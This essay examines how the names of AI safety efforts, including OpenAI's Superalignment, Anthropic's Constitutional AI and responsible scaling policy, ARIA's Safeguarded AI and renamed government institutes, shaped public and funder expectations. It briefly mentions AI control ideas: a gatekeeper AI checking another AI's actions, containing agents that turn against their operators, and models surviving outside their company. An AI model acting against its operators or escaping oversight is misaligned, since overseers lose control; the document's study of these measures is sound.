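Journalists and customers usually learn the names AI companies give their safety work from announcements. OpenAI's "Superalignment" and Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" and "responsible scaling policy" all drew prominent criticism. The companies had also made explicit promises as part of "Superalignment" and "responsible scaling", so it is hard to tell how much of the criticism of those two was about their names.

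### "Superalignment" and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The name was short for "superintelligence alignment". Other teams would continue to work on the safety of existing models such as ChatGPT, so the term had a narrower technical meaning than "alignment", though a newcomer might take it to mean an especially thorough kind.

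The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then multiply its work with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", and that it would count the problems as solved only once the evidence had convinced other researchers.

OpenAI was less careful about the resources, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Secured to date" makes this a fixed amount. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the pledge covered 20,000 of them, which would be 2% of the total once the company had a million. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which sounds like a fifth of all the compute the company would ever own.

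The team didn't know exactly what the pledge meant either. In Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips, the team would get 20,000 throughout, 5,000 throughout, or at most 2,000 for the first three years. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year that OpenAI was behind schedule.

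OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, replied that they would keep improving its safety work, with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In Kahn's account of the reply, they did not explain what had happened to the computing power.

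Most people understood OpenAI's pledge of computing power as a promise to the team, including a commentator for the legal website Lawfare, who concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI could have argued that it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, since the announcement called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected others to contribute. But OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

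These critics judged OpenAI by the 20% figure, much as van Lente's theory that promises turn into requirements would predict. They did not complain that the word "Superalignment" had misled them. If OpenAI had made the same pledge to a "long-term alignment group", the criticism would have been almost identical. The grand name may have made a team of about 25 people more newsworthy, but so did the involvement of Sutskever, who had helped found the company and had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

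### "Constitutional AI" and public consent

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to train a model with less human supervision. The developers write principles in ordinary language, and the model revises its own answers to fit them. Training then favours answers that follow the principles over those that don't. For example, a user might ask how to get a dangerous sequence past a DNA company's screening, and the model's first draft might help. When prompted to reconsider anything dangerous or illegal in the draft, the model writes a refusal instead, and training makes such refusals more likely.

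The paper's subtitle, "Harmlessness from AI Feedback", describes the method without comparing it to law. Legal scholars responded to the main title, "Constitutional AI". In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Abiri approves of published principles because people can debate them, but objects that they don't reveal why a model gave a particular answer, and that a company that writes them alone is in effect asking everyone else to trust its political choices. Abiri proposes that citizens help draft a constitution through hearings and assemblies, that developers be required to use it in training, and that "AI courts" help apply it.

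The complaint about trust would apply whatever the method was called, since a company that trains a widely used model always has to choose some values for it. The proposed remedy depends much more on the word "constitutional". Abiri wants an approach that "takes the constitutional analogy seriously", and the name "harmlessness from AI feedback" would have offered no such analogy. Under that name, a critic might have asked for an audit or a regulator, but probably not for a constitution written by the public.

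In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, compared it with the US Constitution and concluded that it "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy", because its designers wrote it without the consent of the people it may affect. Frazier also found no explicit procedure for resolving conflicts between its values, as courts do for a national constitution. He thought Anthropic had chosen the word "constitution" to signal that the values had more than technical or commercial importance. If so, the company wanted some of the word's prestige, and it is fair to ask whether the document deserves it.

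Anthropic has explained the word "constitution" in two ways. *Claude's new constitution* says that the company does not intend "a rigid legal document", and that legal constitutions needn't be rigid either. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Anthropic means "what constitutes Claude", or its fundamental nature. Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at the company, thought the constitution read less like a charter than like screenwriters' notes on a character.

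Neither explanation fully answers the legal scholars, whose objection was more about who wrote the document than how rigid it is. Readers who expect something like a law also have some basis for it, because Anthropic still uses the word "constitution" in its legal sense. It treats the document as "the final authority" on Claude's behaviour, and wants all other training to be consistent with its letter and spirit. Rozenshtein points out that the text ranks Anthropic above the businesses that use Claude, and those businesses above their customers, which he calls a constitutional structure.

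Such a reader might also expect the constitution to apply to every version of Claude. Anthropic wrote it for the general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Rozenshtein, a spokesperson said that models for the US military would not necessarily have the same constitution.

Other objections have little to do with the title. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes a complaint that the constitution avoids hard questions, such as whether Claude's loyalty to Anthropic could affect its answers to researchers investigating the company. Shany, a law professor, still considered its publication a step in the right direction.

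OpenAI has a similar document with a plainer name, the "Model Spec". If legal scholars had raised the question of public consent much less often about the Model Spec, this would be some evidence that the word "constitution" prompted the question. The evidence would be imperfect because the documents also differ in content, and Anthropic's devotes far more space to the model's character.

### "Responsible scaling" and the option to stop

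Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023. Scaling a model means training a larger one with more data and computing power. The policy consisted mostly of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The first version stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

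Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards, objected to the name a month later in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. A safety test should help to decide whether to build a larger model, but "responsible scaling" implies that the company will build it. Campos asked whether any test result would make Anthropic stop for two years. If the chance of catastrophe was as high as 1%, as several experts had told him, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. He suggested the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

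Campos worried most that policymakers might adopt a weak policy and believe they had dealt with the risk, because it would differ from a strong one only in technical details. This prediction about the label's effect is plausible, but Campos had no evidence from officials. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* notes that British government guidance used the very similar phrase "responsible capability scaling". Officials were evidently comfortable with the wording, but this doesn't show that it misled them.

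Most of the essay was about the policy's content. It objected that Anthropic had called a certain class of model "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company, without saying whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. IAPS used "responsible scaling" in the title of its own publication and also asked for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify, so one can share this objection without disliking the name.

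Supporters defended the policy but did not discuss its name. One commenter agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought writing them into law would make better regulation easier later. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, agreed that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He argued that they still reduced risk, partly by making a pause more likely if developers couldn't put protections in place quickly enough. This partly answers Campos, because it means the policy allowed for a pause, which its name did not suggest.

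Other companies wrote similar documents but did not copy the name. OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework" and Google DeepMind has a "Frontier Safety Framework". Neither title implies that the company will build the next model. Their choice of names may have nothing to do with Campos's argument, since companies seldom want to use a competitor's slogan.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version included a commitment to pause development, and PC Gamer reported that the new one dropped it. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It replaced some requirements with "public goals" that it would grade itself on and that were not "hard commitments". The first reason supports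 Campos's complaint that the thresholds were too vague.

Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses preparing to hear the Sirens. Another replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them that way more than a dozen times.

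These people based their expectations on the text of the policy and conversations with staff. The title suggested the opposite, and anyone who had read "responsible scaling" as Campos did would have been less surprised when the commitment to pause disappeared. Campos's alternative might even have made the reaction worse, because people expect a company to keep "commitments", even voluntary ones, whereas it can revise a policy without much embarrassment.

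Anthropic did change wording inside the policy when readers found it unclear. In April 2026, it clarified two passages, in one case to make explicit that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but it kept the title (Anthropic, 2026). By December, the policy was at version 3.4, and its page on Anthropic's website had the words "a voluntary framework" directly under the title (Anthropic, 2026). "Voluntary" is half of what Campos had asked for, though nothing suggests that Anthropic was responding to the essay.

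*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, judging by the models it expected to build. Later that month it delayed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time.

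The six-week delay shows that a company with a "scaling" policy can slow down, but it was much shorter than the two years Campos had asked about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI development but still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Campos was right that the name assumes further scaling, but that assumption matches the company's intentions fairly well.

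### "Frontier AI"

Some terms used by AI companies have spread well beyond them. "Frontier AI" became common in 2023, and LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the term as central to that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Gina Helfrich argued in a 2024 paper that people should reject the term because it adds to hype, draws attention away from present harms to hypothetical future ones, and recalls the colonial idea of a frontier as empty land open to settlers.

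*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* defends the term "frontier" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that policy should cover other models too. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous when it is no longer at the frontier. This criticism concerns the term's scope more than false assurance, because "frontier" doesn't imply that a model is safe.

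### Three cases chosen for their fame

"Superalignment", "Constitutional AI" and "responsible scaling" are well known partly because people argued about them. Hardly anyone discussed the names companies gave to many other teams, methods and documents. Three disputes would be a high rate if companies had chosen ten names in all, but only 1% if they had chosen 300. The three cases alone can't show how often names are disputed or how much effect a typical name has.

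Reactions to these names can show what kinds of expectation a name may create, and readers can use them to judge roughly which criticisms depended on the name. The table is based on a hypothetical in which each company kept the content and any promises the same but chose a duller name.

| Name | Duller alternative | Criticism that would probably remain | Criticism that would probably weaken or disappear |
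|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Long-term alignment group | OpenAI did not deliver the computing power | Very little |
| Constitutional AI | Training on written principles | A private company chooses the values | The document lacks the public consent that a constitution needs |
| Responsible scaling policy | Model risk policy | The thresholds are vague, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | The name assumes that scaling will continue |

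The name probably mattered most for "Constitutional AI". Anthropic had not promised that the public would help write the principles, so the expectation of public consent had to come largely from the word "constitutional". Critics could quote OpenAI's 20% pledge and Anthropic's commitment to pause, which were more definite than a name. Names may have the most influence where a company has promised nothing specific, but three cases chosen for their fame can only suggest this.

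## What funders and governments did with the names

Grant decisions, programme budgets and government orders show what institutions did with a name, but rarely why they did it. The largest share of this evidence comes from research funding.

### Promotional words in grant applications

If strong words impress funders, applications that contain more of them should win money more often. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, tested this on successful and rejected applications to three large funders. Their main sample was 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, from 2015 to 2022. They also studied 2,649 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 561 to the National Science Foundation, all from one American university.

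The researchers measured what share of each proposal's words came from a list of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary". The typical share was about 1%. In the Danish sample, each extra percentage point was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender, and for the year and type of grant. In their model, a proposal with the typical share has a 14.8% chance of success, and one with a share one point higher has about a 20% chance. The link was somewhat weaker in the American applications, at about 34% higher odds per point.

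This doesn't show that promotional words caused proposals to be funded. The words may go with something else that helps a proposal get funded and that the researchers couldn't measure, such as strong preliminary data or help from a good grants office. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words were more novel, judging by how unusual their combinations of cited work were. But novelty is a poor explanation for the funding result, because the novelty scores did not predict which proposals got funded. In a computer experiment that altered the promotional language, they found that such words may improve the impression a proposal makes, though a better impression may not change the funding decision.

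*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* reports a similar link in more than 11,000 funded and rejected biomedical grant applications. The odds of funding were more than 50% higher for applications with more promotional language. The paper also calls for causal studies before anyone draws conclusions about how such language affects funding decisions.

The list of 139 words came from Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*. They studied the abstracts of 901,717 funded NIH projects and identified promotional adjectives whose frequency changed between 1985 and 2020. Of these, 130 became more common and nine became rarer. The share of abstracts with at least one of them rose from 72% to 97%, so by 2020 a single promotional adjective is unlikely to have made an application stand out. Millar and colleagues had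 no rejected applications to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the words helped applicants win funding.

Part of the pressure comes from funders. Millar and colleagues point out that NIH tells reviewers to score "significance" and "innovation", so applicants who call a project significant and innovative are partly responding to the scoring criteria. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) later examined 2.4 million journal abstracts about NIH-funded research. It found that 133 of the 139 adjectives had become more common there too, and concluded that this was partly a downstream effect of the language in applications. Researchers who put "guaranteed" in the name of a safety agenda to help win a grant might similarly find the word hard to drop when they report their results.

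These studies are only indirect evidence about the names of AI agendas. The list contains "safer", "rigorous" and "robust", but not "safe", "guaranteed", "provable", "verified" or "aligned". The average Danish proposal had 2,859 words, so one percentage point is about 29 words spread through the text, and nobody can work out from this what one word in a title does.

*Hedging Your Bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, 2013) compared how executives used the label "nanotechnology" with their firms' technical abilities. Some executives claimed the label, some distanced themselves from it, and many hedged. Technical ability alone did not explain these choices. Executives also considered how vague the label was, what it would signal, and whether using it would damage their credibility. They clearly expected the label to matter, as did the researchers who relabelled their work to qualify for sustainability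 funding. The study did not test whether investors would have judged the same firm differently under another label.

### The money behind "guaranteed safety"

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where David Dalrymple ran a programme, is the clearest case of a funder adopting the vocabulary of guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years. The programme's name is fairly modest, because "safeguarded" describes a protection rather than a result, but the plan behind it had a bolder subtitle, "constructing guaranteed safety".

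*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check what another AI was about to do in a particular setting, such as an electricity grid. The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a common doubt. Sceptics thought nobody could specify what "safe" means in the real world, so researchers would build tools for describing that world mathematically. They would then train a system that could meet such a specification, to answer the doubt that it could ever be competitive. Finally, they would get an organisation to use such a system, which sceptics thought none would do.

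Dalrymple also gave an example of what the guarantee might look like:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The left side is a probability calculated from the mathematical model of the surroundings. Even if that model were perfect, a system could satisfy this specification and still harm someone in nearly one deployment in ten thousand. The one-in-ten-thousand figure was only an illustration.

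ARIA also published an accessible version of the plan with a different subtitle, "Constructing safety by design". In this version, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) explained that the programme would now also consider estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", the weakest kind of assurance that counts as guaranteed safe AI. The milder subtitle suits that weaker requirement better. Officials who read different versions could have come away with different ideas of what ARIA had promised.

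ARIA's publicity compared the goal with the safety people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, repeated the comparison and promised "quantitative safety guarantees". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) used the same phrase for the work of nine research teams. The phrase kept the qualifier "quantitative" as it passed from the funder to the public notice and then to the university. Readers can tell from the qualifier that the guarantee involves a number, but not that the number depends on a model.

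ARIA might have backed the plan with £59 million even without the strong wording in its name. Dalrymple both wrote the plan and directed the programme, so he did not need the name to persuade a distant funder. ARIA also looks for ideas that others consider unlikely to work.

### A programme that kept its name and changed its plan

In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the second part of the programme, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit for machine-learning research. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains in an interview that the most advanced AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

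In 2026 the agency also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had answered the critics of guaranteed safe AI a year earlier, became director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May, in a new plan titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann added a political reason for the change. The original programme was meant to convince governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but she wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

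| | 2024 to early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme name | Safeguarded AI | Safeguarded AI |
| Subtitle of the plan | "Constructing guaranteed safety" or "Constructing safety by design" | None |
| Aim on the programme's web page | Safety standards for "transformational AI" | Fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
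| Machine-learning research | £18 million planned | Cancelled, with the money moved to software tools |
| Total budget | £59 million | £59 million |
| Wider theme | "Mathematics for Safe AI" | "Trust Everything, Everywhere" |

Somebody who followed only the name and the budget would not have noticed the changes between the 2024 and 2026 plans. Even the internal labels could mislead, because "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in the 2024 plan and means applications in the 2026 one. Ammann added an appendix to explain this.

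What the guarantee covered also changed. In 2024 it was mainly an AI system acting in the world. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described providing "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" for the code, control systems and models that AI produces. This fits some advocates' earlier, narrower reading of the agenda, in which the proof covers what an AI makes rather than the AI itself.

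The funding documents have become more careful to state the conditions on which proofs depend. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for verified security software and warned applicants that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may leave out real attacks, and that assumptions may fail once the software is in use. The agency also planned to pay for protection against these failures. Teams would build and verify software for six weeks, and an independent group would then spend a week trying to break it. ARIA later put the condition in the same sentence as the promise, asking for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

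In the same call, ARIA limited its claim to "pure cyber" attacks, in which somebody sends data to a machine and exploits faulty code. It excluded attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. It estimated that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so a complete success would leave 60–70% of the losses untouched. Yet the call also describes "provably secure" boundaries between systems, and the December page says the projects could bring "provable security" to widely used software and hardware. A reader of that page would probably expect protection against much more than a third of the losses.

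AI is expected to help with verification because proving software correct takes people so long. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. By December the agency was funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI could produce such proofs for software and hardware in real use.

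Under Van Lente's theory that promises turn into requirements, a programme that promised guaranteed safety for power grids and then switched to firewalls should run into trouble. ARIA's documents show no such trouble, since the total budget stayed the same. But this is a weak test of the theory, because no guarantee had failed, the agency had a reasonable explanation for changing course, and it encourages its directors to do so. The theory is also about sponsors who hold researchers to an announcement, and here the sponsor itself rewrote the announcement.

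### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Researchers adopted the broad term "safety" around 2015. In 2025 governments removed it from the names of several bodies that test AI models. Some of these bodies changed their work more than others.

| Old name | New name | What else changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | It gained a team on criminal misuse, and ministers ruled out a focus on bias or free speech | Tests for dangerous abilities, and research on alignment |
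| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | It put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on assessing foreign models | Voluntary testing agreements with companies, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | It stated a narrower focus on the science of testing | Joint work on how to evaluate models |

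Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, which was mostly right. In 2024 Dalrymple had described the institute's job as technical work that directly informs policy, and that description still fitted after the renaming. In July 2025 the institute, now with "security" in its name, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research that most researchers would call AI safety. The new crime team and the exclusion of bias were real changes, but much smaller than the new name might suggest.

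In the United States, the wording of research agreements changed before the institute's name did. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent body, had sent its research partners a revised agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped work on tracing where digital content comes from. The agency had therefore changed the tasks as well as the vocabulary about three months before the institute was renamed in June.

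These cases also show why it is hard to tell whether a new name has any effect. A new government in Washington and new priorities in London could explain the changes in both the names and the work. If companies found it easier to cooperate with a "security" institute than with a "safety" one, the reason might be the word, the end of work they disliked, or the politics behind both changes.

### What "AI security" refers to

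The replacement word is also ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities*, the field-wide agenda of 2026, warns that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattacks or the consequences of advanced AI for national security. If a foreign spy steals a powerful model from the company that trained it, that is a failure of AI security in the first sense. An ordinary customer who uses the model to design a pathogen threatens national security without breaking into anything.

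The agenda uses a fairly wide version of the first meaning. It includes guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and containing AI agents that turn against their operators. Many researchers would call the last of these AI safety or AI control. A change from "safety" to "security" can therefore leave a research team's work unchanged or exclude the team altogether, depending on which definition its funder uses.

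The experts behind the agenda ranked clearer terminology ninth among the field's most cost-effective priorities, but not among its ten most important. The agenda suggests surveying how researchers and policymakers use the main terms, and testing whether new definitions improve understanding. Such tests would be unusual, since the International Atomic Energy Agency and the American chemical engineers apparently wrote their definitions without checking how the public understood them. It also warns against standardising terms too early, because some disputes over words reflect disagreement about goals.

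Safety and security are harder to distinguish in Chinese, where the ordinary word *anquan* covers both. A literal translation could give the British institute the same name before and after it was renamed in February 2025. A translator who wants to keep the two apart has to add an explanation or use a less common word, and a diplomat reading a joint statement on AI *anquan* has to infer from context which one the signatories meant.

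### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

In September 2026 the US government tried to rename artificial intelligence itself. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when President Trump complained that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". He later tried out "supreme intelligence" and asked his followers on social media to vote on alternatives. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the new term would be "Super Intelligence", or SI, and presented the change as a test of his power.

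A State Department official then told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" in all their documents. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that extended the rule to the whole executive branch, as far as the law allows. Under the order, officials will not even "acknowledge" the old term. The stated reason is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Trump himself said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

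The new label probably had a commercial motive too. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reported that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centres. It described the label as part of an effort to improve AI's public image. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, had begun to call data centres "super intelligence factories".

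The order shows how far authority can impose a name, because compliance varied widely between groups. People inside government complied quickly. By 13 November the homeland security secretary was correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a failure that had grounded flights across the country, though Hendrix thought the secretary might have been half joking.

Companies were more selective. Elon Musk said he would rename a business unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on a call with investors. Zuckerberg had long used "superintelligence" as a brand, so his case is weak evidence of the order's effect. Some company representatives told Lawler they would say "SI" to the president and federal agencies, while others did not expect the term to spread further. A lobbyist quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026)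 predicted that companies would use it "when it has to be used".

The order binds only the federal government, but on 8 October Trump warned that the White House would treat anyone who refused the term as an "ENEMY". Executives who depend on federal contracts and permits had good reason to use the term whatever they thought of it. Their use of it is evidence of the president's influence, not of a change in how they see the technology.

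In a YouGov poll reported by Lawler, 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term, 9% chose "super intelligence", and 38% picked neither. YouGov ran the poll within about a week of Trump's speech, when most people had hardly heard the new term, and familiarity alone would favour the old one. YouGov also asked only which name was better, so the poll can't show whether people who read about "SI" would expect more of the technology, or fear it less, than people who read the same text about "AI".

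People might well fear "super intelligence" more than "artificial intelligence". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome". This is one expert's guess, but it would be easy to test by repeating Langer and colleagues' experiment with the story about Chris and adding "super intelligence" to the terms.

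The new term also had an established meaning. The historian Ronald Kline pointed out that "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence and not just simulating it. Writers on AI risk, like OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, use "superintelligence" in that sense. Under the order, a federal agency would use the same term for a spam filter. An official who receives a report on "the safety of super intelligence" may have to open it to find out whether it concerns faulty software in a benefits office or machines that could overpower their makers. Neither the AI companies nor the safety researchers asked for this ambiguity, and researchers who worry about superintelligence may now need another word for it.

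"Artificial intelligence" began as an umbrella term, which scientists chose in the 1950s, according to AFP, because it was abstract enough to bring mathematicians, psychologists and engineers together. Many of them disliked it. In 1969 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, thought it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". The name spread because researchers, and later companies, found it useful, not because a government imposed it. "Super intelligence" has had only a few months of official use, so a second poll after a year or two would be a better guide to its chances of catching on than the first.
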